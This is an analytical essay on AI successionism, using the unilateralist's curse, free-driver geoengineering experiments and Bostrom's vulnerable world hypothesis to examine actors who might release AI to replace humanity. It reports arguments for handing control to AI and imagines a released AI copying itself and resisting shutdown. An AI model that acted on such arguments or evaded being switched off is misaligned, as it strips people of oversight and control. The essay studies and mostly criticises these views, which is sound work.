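Actors can also disagree about which step to take when several would benefit them all. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* discusses bargaining problems of this kind, in which there are several outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. For example, two governments might both prefer any of several AI treaties to no treaty, but each want a different one.

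It is also hard to decide whose views should count. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a step that two of the three actors able to take it support, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose. A vote among the three actors would approve it. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that some people may be unable to take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A vote among the actors able to take the step would exclude those people.

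For successionists, the most important disagreement is likely to be about whose welfare to count. Suppose that a release lowers the welfare of each of a hundred people by 3 units but creates a thousand machines with 1 unit of welfare each. The total change is −300 if we count only the people and +700 if we also count the machines. A successionist could accept total welfare as the standard and sincerely claim that the release meets it. Her critics could reply that machines have no welfare, or that the welfare of beings who would exist only because of the release should not help to justify it.

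In the simplest case, the release fails all three standards. Suppose 99 people would each lose 3, one successionist would gain 2, and nobody else counts. Then most people oppose the release, the total is −295, and not everybody benefits. A critic of the successionist can object without settling which standard is correct, but she has to defend leaving the machines out of the count. More evidence about how the release would affect people cannot settle whether the machines should be included.

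### Three tests for telling the actors apart

The same action can come from an error or an offset, so it helps to ask how the actor's decision would respond to other things:

- Would better evidence about the effects change her decision?
- If she had correctly foreseen the result, would she regret bringing it about?
- Does the fact that others held back give her a reason to doubt her own judgement?

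The answer to each question is yes for the first laboratory head and no for the second, at least if her approval of replacement does not depend on any uncertain fact. The question about other people's restraint comes from the difference between oil tracts and antique chairs. Other laboratories' caution is informative to someone trying to estimate the same thing they are, but much less so to someone who already agrees with them about the effects and likes those effects.

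These tests can mislead. An actor who shares everyone's goal may still ignore good evidence out of stubbornness or, like many bidders in common-value auctions, fail to ask why nobody else has acted. The tests should therefore be about what an actor would do if she reasoned well. Even then, an actor who would stop if given good evidence may not share the reference goal. The actor with an offset of +2 would hold back if she knew that V was −3, but she would go ahead if she knew it was −1, and her critics would still oppose that step.

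The answers can also depend on which facts are in doubt. A successionist who cares whether the machines are conscious might ignore evidence about what happens to people, but stop if she learned that the machines feel nothing. She would regret a release that replaced people with unconscious machines. Other laboratories' restraint should make her hesitate if they held back because they doubted that the machines were conscious, but not if they held back because they wanted people to survive. Her decision, like the sale of a painting, has both a common component and a private one.

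In the geoengineering example, Bostrom and his co-authors stipulate that each of the twenty nations is judging what serves the common good, so the answer to all three questions should be yes for the twentieth nation, which goes ahead. If it learned that the cooling would do more harm than good worldwide, it would stop. It would also regret going ahead, and it ought to wonder what the other nineteen had noticed.

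But suppose the twentieth nation has very hot summers and wants them cooler, whatever happens elsewhere. It correctly expects the cooling to reduce rainfall abroad. Evidence about that rainfall would not change its decision, and it would not regret the result. The other nations' refusal might show only that they have different climates. The sulphate particles and the fall in temperature are the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only the release could not tell which case it was.

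A real nation would probably fall somewhere in between. It might care mostly about its own climate but be unsure how well the particles would work, which matters to all twenty nations. It would have reason to reconsider if the others held back because they doubted the technology, but not if they were protecting their own harvests.

A permanent member of the Security Council acts alone by blocking a step rather than taking one, so other members' support for the step should make it hesitate. If the United States really vetoed the 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements to protect peace talks, convincing evidence that the resolution would help the talks should have changed its vote, and the other members' support should have counted as some evidence of this. If it vetoed the resolution mainly to protect an ally, neither the evidence nor the support should have made much difference.

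An observer can learn more from repeated decisions than from a single one. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union often vetoed membership applications in the early years of the United Nations, and that Russia and China later blocked resolutions on Syria. In the model, errors average zero, so a member that only makes mistakes should err sometimes for a type of resolution and sometimes against it. An offset pushes in the same direction every time. A long series of vetoes that all favour one interest is therefore evidence of an offset, although a government with a lasting false belief about the facts could produce the same record.

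## When the most extreme capable actor decides

If spraying aerosols into the atmosphere is cheap enough, a nation that simply wants cooler summers can set the temperature for everybody without persuading other nations. Economists have modelled this situation and tested it in experiments, so it offers a useful comparison with a laboratory head who wants machines to replace people.

### How one country sets the temperature

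*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) contrasts two responses to climate change. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere might cost only about $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford, so the danger is that countries do too much rather than too little. Weitzman calls the country that wants the most cooling the free driver.

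In his model, each country i has a preferred level of cooling, xᵢ. It suffers a loss if the actual level, y, is higher or lower:

loss = λ(y − xᵢ) if there is too much cooling

loss = (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if there is too little

λ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every country. Weitzman suggests 3/4 because he thinks overdoing geoengineering is probably more dangerous than underdoing it. At that value, a unit of excess cooling is three times as bad as a unit of missing cooling.

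Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. The fifth can add particles until the level reaches 10, whatever the other four do. If nobody can remove the particles, the level stays at 10.

| Preferred cooling | Loss if the level is 0 | Loss if the level is 1 | Loss if the level is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
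| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3.75 | 25.5 |

The free driver gets exactly what it wants, and the total loss is more than six times what it would be with no geoengineering. Weitzman notes that with other preferences, the free driver's choice might still be better than no geoengineering.

As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the highest value in the group, but here that value is a preference rather than an estimate. Even if all five countries agreed about what the particles do, the level would still be 10. A sixth country able to spray could only raise the level or leave it unchanged.

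Releasing an AI is usually a yes-or-no decision rather than a choice of level. If nobody makes errors, the release happens whenever the largest value offset among the capable actors is greater than the harm. Cooling is a closer comparison when builders can choose how much control to hand over to machines, because the builder who wants to hand over the most may then set the level for everyone.

### A vote that limits the free driver

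Weitzman proposes a voting rule in which a share λ of voters must approve any increase in the level of cooling, while a share 1 − λ can lower it. With λ = 3/4, an increase needs three quarters of voters and a decrease needs one quarter.

In the five-country example, four countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough to pass. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so that proposal would fail. A proposal to return to 0 would get one vote out of five, just short of a quarter. The level therefore settles at 1, where the total loss is smallest.

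This match is not a coincidence. Let F be the share of voters who already have as much cooling as they want, or more. A small increase costs each of them λ per unit and saves everyone else 1 − λ per unit, so the average loss changes by

λF − (1 − λ)(1 − F) = F − (1 − λ)

An increase reduces the total loss only while F is below 1 − λ, that is, while more than a share λ of voters still want more. Weitzman proves that, in his model, the level that no vote can overturn always minimises the total loss.

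The result of the vote doesn't depend on how extreme anyone's preference is. If the fifth country wanted 100 units instead of 10, free driving would raise the level to 100, but the vote would still set it at 1.

The proof requires every voter to have the same λ, which Weitzman calls a very strong assumption. If the fifth country suffered far more than the others from each missing unit, more cooling might reduce the total loss, but the vote would not reflect that. He also says he has no good answer for why countries would agree to be bound by the rule. The free driver has the least reason to agree, because in the example it loses 2.25 if it accepts the vote and nothing if it refuses.

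### Experiments with free drivers

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in two-person teams that each represented a country, although the instructions never mentioned climate.

In each round, a team received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units of "cooling" at 4 tokens each. It lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the group's total differed from the team's preferred level, which was 2, 6 or 10. Teams played ten rounds in groups of two, then fifteen in groups of six that had two teams for each preferred level. Every team knew these numbers.

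In a group of six, total earnings are highest when the group produces 6 units. But a team that wants 10 units has a reason to produce more, because each extra unit costs it 4 tokens and saves it 10. The groups produced 9.8 units on average, and the teams that wanted 10 supplied 86 per cent of them. Groups earned 82 per cent of the maximum possible.

In half the sessions, teams could also cancel other teams' units for the same 4 tokens each. The average total then fell to 5.97, almost exactly the efficient level of 6, but individual totals varied widely. Only 4.4 per cent were exactly 6, while about 23 per cent were zero or below and about 16 per cent were 15 or more. Groups earned just 34 per cent of what was possible.

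| Team's preferred level | Average tokens earned per round, without cancelling | Average tokens earned per round, with cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

Every type of team was worse off when teams could fight back. Teams that wanted 2 units earned less than half as much as they had by tolerating the free drivers.

A later experiment by a different group found a similar total. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, had 192 students at the University of Wyoming play as individuals in groups of three, with new partners each round. The groups produced an average of 10.01 units, although the efficient level was again 6. The players who wanted 10 supplied only 64 per cent of the total. The others supplied the rest, although in theory they should have produced nothing. When players had unequal numbers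 of tokens, the average fell slightly, to 9.15.

In another version, the group's level was the highest amount any one player produced, rather than the sum. This version is probably closer to AI, since several weak systems may not add up to a dangerous one. The level averaged 9.48, and the players who wanted 10 now produced 9.11 themselves.

Paying free drivers to hold back helped less than theory predicts. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, compared the 2020 results with new sessions that allowed payments between teams. If a group of six teams cut its total from 10 to 6, the two teams that wanted 10 would together lose 64 tokens, while each of the other four would gain 40. Any two of those four could have paid for the cut and still gained. But when teams could make any offer, the average total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, which could easily have been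 chance. A simpler scheme with a few fixed offers lowered it to 8.2. Many offers were too small to benefit both sides, and teams did not accept some that would have.

These experiments separate free driving from the curse, because players knew exactly what each unit would do and so could not overestimate its value. But the experimenters assigned the preferences, and the students in Bologna earned only about 20 euros each. The results show that people tend to follow these incentives when they have them. They are much weaker evidence of how governments or people with strong views about the future of humanity would behave.

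### The apocalyptic residual

The countries in Weitzman's model disagree about how much cooling is best, but none of them wants a disaster. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers people who might want one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

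According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Many people want money, power or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

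His main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if the American government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

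Bostrom thinks that once the method was widely known, hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Some would act out of hatred or for revenge, others because of delusions or as part of an extortion plot, and a few just to see what would happen. The proportion of people willing to do this could be tiny, because so many would have the means.

The unilateralist's curse could also give the apocalyptic residual its weapon through someone else's honest mistake. Bostrom suggests that an opponent of the ban might publish the secret, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Similarly, a developer who sincerely believed in openness could publish the weights of a very capable AI model, and a successionist who could never have trained such a model could download it.

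Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two.

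### Whether successionists belong in this category

Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual by what its members would do, whatever their motives. A successionist who would release a system that she expects to kill everyone, herself included, seems to qualify, because she would be destroying human civilisation despite grave harm to herself.

Whether she would be destroying civilisation depends on how we define destruction. For his hypothesis, Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. A release that killed most people would count, however well the machines did afterwards. But if people gradually had fewer children while machines took over a growing economy, humanity could disappear without either threshold being reached.

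Bostrom also mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which would involve the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent loss of most of its potential. Machines that people built would presumably qualify as such life, so a successionist could argue that no such catastrophe had happened if they flourished. Critics would reply that machines without experiences would not be life worth preserving, or that the loss of humanity would be a catastrophe in any case.

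The motives also differ. Unlike someone who blows up a city out of hatred, someone who believes, like the researcher at the New York symposium, that something of the human spirit would live on in AI systems sees replacement as continuing or creating something valuable. Evidence that the machines would not be conscious might stop a conditional successionist, but it would not matter to a nihilist.

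Successionists may also find it easier to gain power. Someone who openly planned to destroy cities would struggle to find investors or a well-paid job, while a successionist can work on AI alongside people who want it for ordinary reasons. Bostrom has a separate category for cases in which powerful actors have ordinary incentives to do enormous damage, such as fear that a rival will strike first. An AI race driven by profit could belong in that category, and a successionist could take part in it without any unusual sacrifice until the final release.

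Some successionists, especially unconditional ones, might act as members of the apocalyptic residual would, without sharing the destructive motives that the name suggests. Treating the two groups as one makes sense when estimating how much harm they could do, but it is misleading about what might change their minds.

### Why this can be harder to prevent than the curse

Unlike a mistaken actor, an actor who wants the result is unmoved by better evidence. The two may also differ in how they become able to take the step and in what they would give up to take it.

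The basic model of the curse starts with a fixed group of capable actors. But successionists, who want machines to replace humanity, have a special reason to join that group, so they can be much more common among the heads of AI laboratories than among the people able to lead one. To take invented numbers, suppose that 1 per cent of the people able to lead a laboratory are successionists, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to end up doing so. They would then make up about 9 per cent of laboratory heads. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one has a successionist in charge would be 38 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if successionists had no special interest in the job.

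Nielsen suggests that early warnings about the dangers of AI inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies. He gives no evidence for this impression. If he is right, a warning that AI could replace humanity might also attract people who would welcome that.

Optimists are also drawn to building AI, but an optimist who discovers shortly before release that her system is dangerous has a reason to stop.

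The prospect of personal loss is also less likely to deter a successionist than someone acting by mistake. Someone who takes a very harmful step by mistake usually favours it only slightly, so the prospect of a modest loss is often enough to stop her. Suppose that taking the step would make the actor personally worse off by the equivalent of 1 unit of value. In the earlier example, if all hundred actors share the goal, this would reduce the chance that any of them acts from 12.6 to 0.3 per cent. But it would reduce a successionist's chance of acting only from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent. A successionist willing to die for the outcome would be even harder to deter.

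None of this means that a deliberate release is more likely than a mistaken one. Anyone can make a mistake, but perhaps few people want humanity replaced. The successionist risk exists only if at least one of the five laboratory heads is a successionist, whereas the curse applies even if none is, because any of them could make a mistake.

### What an extreme actor still needs

The apocalyptic residual does no harm unless some of its members have the means, and they have not had nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain them. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is believed ever to have had any.

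The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, rather than knowing how to build one. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who thought that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. No easy way to make plutonium is publicly known, and an international treaty controls its distribution. The need for computing power may be a similar obstacle to building AGI, though a weaker one if its cost keeps falling.

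Free driving also depends on low costs. If each unit in the Bologna experiment had cost 12 tokens instead of 4, no team would have gained by producing any, because a unit could save at most 10 tokens. A free driver must also be able to afford the units. In both experiments, every free driver had enough tokens to reach 10 units alone, so the most extreme actor was capable by design.

If AGI stays expensive, most successionists will be unable to build it, however strongly they want to. But the expense would not stop a successionist who already led a major laboratory or was rich enough to found one.

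Even a laboratory head needs other people, and each person essential to a release can in effect veto it. If twenty employees are essential, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing once they know the release's purpose, the chance that all twenty go along with it is only 36 per cent. But the head might get around these vetoes by replacing those who refuse, hiring people who share her views, or keeping her purpose to herself. Until the release, her project could look just like an ordinary attempt to build AGI.

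The Manhattan Project shows that staff can also continue for reasons of their own. Many of its scientists had justified their work by the danger that Germany would build the bomb first. Rotblat left, but Bostrom points out that many others kept working after Germany's defeat. Szilard argued for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government used it on cities.

The size of the team matters less when a single success is enough to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. An AI system able to displace humanity would be more like the disease than the bomb.

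### Whether others can close off or reverse the step

The first laboratory to build AGI might also prevent others from building it. Suppose that fifty laboratories will eventually be able to build AGI, and that the head of each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a successionist who would use it to replace people. If all fifty get the chance, the probability that at least one uses it this way is 39.5 per cent. If the first to build it stops the others from doing so, the probability is 1 per cent.

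The first system could stop every later project only if it were powerful enough and its owner were willing to use it that way. Using it that way would give the first builder enormous power over everyone else. If she were the successionist, she could prevent other people from choosing a future in which humanity remained in charge. Even in the best case, the world would be exposed to other projects until she acted, and the prospect of deciding the outcome for everybody would give all the laboratories a reason to hurry.

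Geoengineering leaves more room to respond. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles lowered the average temperature by about 0.5 °C, but only for a year or two. A free driver would therefore have to keep spraying, while other governments could see it and try to stop it. Other countries might also release substances that warm the planet. Weitzman assumes that such countermeasures would be difficult, and notes that his prediction depends on this. If every country could freely undo what the others did, no single country's preference would determine the level. But the struggle could leave everyone worse off than the free driver would, as the Bologna teams found.

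People may have no comparable way to respond to a capable AI system. They could shut down a system that ran in one building and did not resist. But if it had copied itself widely, or had become better than people at preventing interference, a single release might be enough, without its builder having to maintain it. A builder who wanted people replaced would also have a reason to remove any way of switching the system off, which a builder who made a mistake would presumably want to keep.

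## What successionists say they want

Real successionists give several different reasons for welcoming replacement. The reasons matter because they determine which facts, if any, could change a successionist's mind.

A conditional successionist approves of replacement only if the successor has certain properties, such as consciousness or a good life. An unconditional successionist approves whether or not the successor has such properties, perhaps because she values intelligence or complexity for its own sake. Some people sound like successionists but are not, because they would prefer humanity to stay in charge. They expect AI to take control and accept this as better than the alternatives.

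### Better lives for the successors

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), sets out a conditional argument in unusual detail. It has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity.
2. Designers will find it comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
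3. If we can make future generations much better off, and the cost to us is low by comparison, we should, even if different beings exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial beings than supporting people.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

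Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the third by comparing it with a more familiar duty. Most people think it would be wrong to get rich by warming the planet. But our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffered from the warming might never have existed without it, and they could not complain that it made them worse off. Shiller argues that if the choice is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being than the alternative. By the same reasoning, he argues, we should choose a better future when we can.

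Shiller also answers the objection that medicine and genetics might perfect human beings instead. He thinks that it would probably be easier to start from scratch, and that even perfected people would need a great deal of farmland. Another objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. He replies that designers could create far more varied beings, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities.

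Attachment to our own descendants is harder to dismiss. *Why I am not a successionist*, an online essay, contrasts two ways chimpanzees might have given way to something better. In one, they evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The essay treats AI replacement as more like the second.

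Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But not every preference for one's own is a prejudice, and few people think a mother should exchange her child for a happier one. Shiller could answer that nobody would have to give up a child, because the last generations would have fewer children. That would still burden everyone who wants children and grandchildren. If they want them badly enough, the burden is not comparatively small, and the third premise no longer applies.

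A sceptic could also argue that no one will ever know whether machines are conscious. Shiller calls this position very reasonable but precarious, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. He allows that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

Shiller does not defend forcing replacement on anyone, and he accepts that people may have a right to go on having children. He imagines humanity shrinking over generations alongside its artificial successors. A laboratory head who followed him would therefore try to persuade people to accept being replaced by machines, rather than release a system that took control from those who objected.

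### Carrying consciousness further

Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, makes consciousness the main condition for succession. According to Vox, he argued there that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said that humanity currently carries it, but that AI might carry it much further and create forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. If so, he suggested, people should let it. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, an episode of his podcast, he describes his aim as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future".

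A successor could be very capable and still fail this condition. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) imagines two extreme outcomes. In one, AIs are like cleverer people who make art, argue about politics and remember humanity fondly. In the other, an unconscious system kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between by default. Only a few ways of processing information might come with consciousness, and music may be an accident of how human brains work. An AI trained ruthlessly for a single goal could lack both.

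Faggella could reply that such an AI would not be worthy, so his argument gives nobody a reason to build it. That reply defends his principle, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular system was worthy before giving it control of the world. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay critical of the view, says that successionists often defend the claim that some form of succession might be good, then rely on the much stronger claim that the one we are likely to get would be.

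Alexander would also object to machines replacing people by force, even if the machines were conscious and creative. He compares this to an alien fleet, more advanced than humanity and with its own hopes and dreams, setting out to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He thinks that people should fight back if they could, and that calling them bigots would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept successors that did not replace people by force.

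Alexander's own position is close to conditional successionism. He thinks the future may not have to be human, but that the AIs he would trust with it will not appear by default. In his view, building a successor to be proud of takes the same work as building one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, conditional successionists need alignment research almost as much as their critics do, because they also want a system with particular properties and could fail to get it.

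Other successionists want the machines to continue something human. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". The AI company researcher who could accept humans not surviving seems to have held a weaker version of this view, since he was satisfied that AI systems had learned from human text. That condition rules out very little, because every large language model meets it, including one that feels nothing.

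### Intelligence and evolution for their own sake

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the movement's founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. Verdon argues that matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns it into disorder, and that life emerged from this process. He concludes that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy and turning it into disorder. E/acc aims to speed this process up.

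This argument does not require the successor to feel anything. Verdon wrote, according to Vox, that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and on its website the movement disclaimed any affinity even for "the human mind structure". Someone could be indifferent to what minds are made of and still care whether they have experiences. Still, of the views described here, e/acc comes closest to unconditional successionism.

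A future can be likely without being good, so the argument has a gap. And if the universe favours these futures as strongly as Verdon believes, they should need little help. Verdon has a partial answer, since he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" that involves faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. If the value of intelligence is a matter of faith, correcting his physics would not refute it, but his physics also gives nobody else a reason to believe in it.

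Liking e/acc does not make someone a successionist. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he wrote in his manifesto that people will always be the masters of technology. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. This shows that he is enthusiastic about fast progress, but not that he wants people to be replaced.

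A related argument concerns humanity's purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that people evolved to mine silicon and create their successors. Davis compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software. Elon Musk has used the same comparison, although Teslo says Musk first became interested in AI in order to oppose successionism. The argument is weak because people can cause something without it being their purpose, as with plastic pollution in the oceans.

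Musk's original opponent was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, whose views are known mainly from other people's accounts. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a Business Insider report that Page called Musk a "specieist" at a birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life forms. The accusation suggests that Page thought digital life would have moral claims. We can't tell from it whether he would have cared if that life felt nothing, so calling him a conditional or an unconditional successionist would be a guess.

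### Sutton's forecast and his reasons for pride

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
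2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Power therefore passes to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced. Patel accepted all four steps. The last step may be the easiest to doubt, since intelligence and power do not always go together even among people. At an event covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of what Sutton said but objected to equating intelligence with dominance. He considered this a patriarchal view of the world that influences many discussions of AI risk.

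Sutton also argues that succession would be good, which a correct forecast alone would not show. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years. He also sees designed intelligence as one of the universe's great stages, after dust, stars and life. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designers who understand intelligence can change it deliberately. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he urged his audience to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, 2026).

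Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls states or atomic bombs, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. This answer seems weak, because people with little control may still not want to lose what they have, and humanity's poor record does not show that a successor would do better.

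Sutton is hard to classify. He praises design without mentioning experience, which makes him sound like an unconditional successionist, but he accepts that some forms of succession would be bad. He also told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This condition concerns how succession happens rather than what the successor is like, and it would rule out the second laboratory head's release, since she replaces people whether or not they agree. But it is hard to see how a change can be both inevitable and voluntary, and Sutton did not explain whether it should still happen if people refused.

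### Accepting a handover to AI

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expected humanity to lose control permanently to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and hoped it would be benevolent. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found this attitude common. People there sometimes call it handoverism.

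The employee is not a successionist, since he would rather people stayed in charge. He accepts a handover because he thinks that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, that people will not be able to control it, and that rule by a benevolent AI is the best remaining possibility. If he changed his mind about any of these, he would have much less reason to accept a handover.

Others find the idea more attractive. In a recent essay quoted by Teslo, Scott Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that handing over to AIs that pursue the good only has to produce a better future than the alternative, which is likely to be far from ideal. It adds that human values will change greatly over long periods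 with or without AI. The essay suggests a deal in which today's values would govern the region of space around us while AIs filled distant regions with whatever has the most value.

Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Comparing succession with the alternative is a fair reply only if people can estimate how both would turn out. A mistake about the AI could be permanent, while people who kept control would have more chances to correct their own mistakes. But this will not reassure anyone who thinks keeping control is impossible.

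Later in November 2026, Axios published a report about Anthropic based on unnamed sources. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, had recently rejected transferring control of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for humans to keep authority over the future.

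Amodei quickly disowned the view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his statement, in which he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people should not give up self-determination to AI even if it made better decisions, just as they should not give it up to an autocracy, whose supporters have long claimed that it decides better than democracy. He often supports letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, but distinguished this from letting it govern. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

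*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical reply, considers this inadequate because a democratic process would start by asking whether to build AGI at all. It also repeats the Axios report's description of a years-old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks now, and anonymous claims about what Anthropic's staff believe are not much stronger, particularly when rivals stand to gain from them. But the criticism about democracy does not depend on either, because a company can reject rule by AI and still make the decision that leads to it.

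Most of the disagreement between handoverists and their critics is about forecasts, but Amodei's comparison with autocracy brings in a difference of values. Two people who agree that an AI would govern slightly better than elected politicians could still disagree about whether to accept it, if one cares only about how well people live and the other also values people governing themselves.

### How each group answers the three tests

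The table below applies the three earlier tests to each group, assuming that the person in question reasons well. It adds a fourth question, whether she would build a successor she knew had no experiences.

| Question | Conditional successionist | Unconditional successionist | Someone who accepts a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would better evidence change her decision? | Yes, if the successor turned out to lack the properties she requires | Only if the successor turned out to be less intelligent or less able to spread | Yes, if people turned out to be able to keep control safely |
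| Would she regret a result she had foreseen? | Not if the successor met her conditions | No | Not if every alternative was worse, though she might still be sad about it |
| Should others' restraint make her doubt herself? | Yes, if they doubted that the successor had those properties | Hardly at all | Yes, if they doubted her forecasts |
| Would she build a successor without experiences? | No, if consciousness is one of her conditions | Yes | Perhaps, if it would look after people |

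The question about experiences identifies people like Faggella, but it does not separate unconditional successionists from people who accept a handover, because someone who wants a wise ruler for humanity may not mind whether the ruler feels anything. A better question for separating those two groups is whether they would still want AI in charge if people could easily and safely keep control. An unconditional successionist would, but the employee who spoke to Teslo presumably would not.

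The original model of the curse still applies to people who accept a handover only for humanity's sake, because they are trying to estimate a common value, namely how well people would live under AI. If several laboratories each judge whether their own system is benevolent enough to rule, the one that most overestimates its system's benevolence is likely to hand over power first. Better evidence would reduce the curse in this case.

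Conditional successionists can suffer from the curse among themselves. Suppose they run ten laboratories, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is conscious. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 per cent. That laboratory could then replace humanity with machines that feel nothing, which the heads of all ten laboratories would consider a disaster. Only the unconditional successionist fully matches the second laboratory head, with hardly any error and a large value offset.

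### Approving of succession and building AI to bring it about

Someone can think succession would be good in principle, oppose efforts to prevent it, or help to develop AI faster without deliberately building a system to take control away from people. The second laboratory head is dangerous because she deliberately builds such a system, and it is much harder to find evidence of real people doing that.

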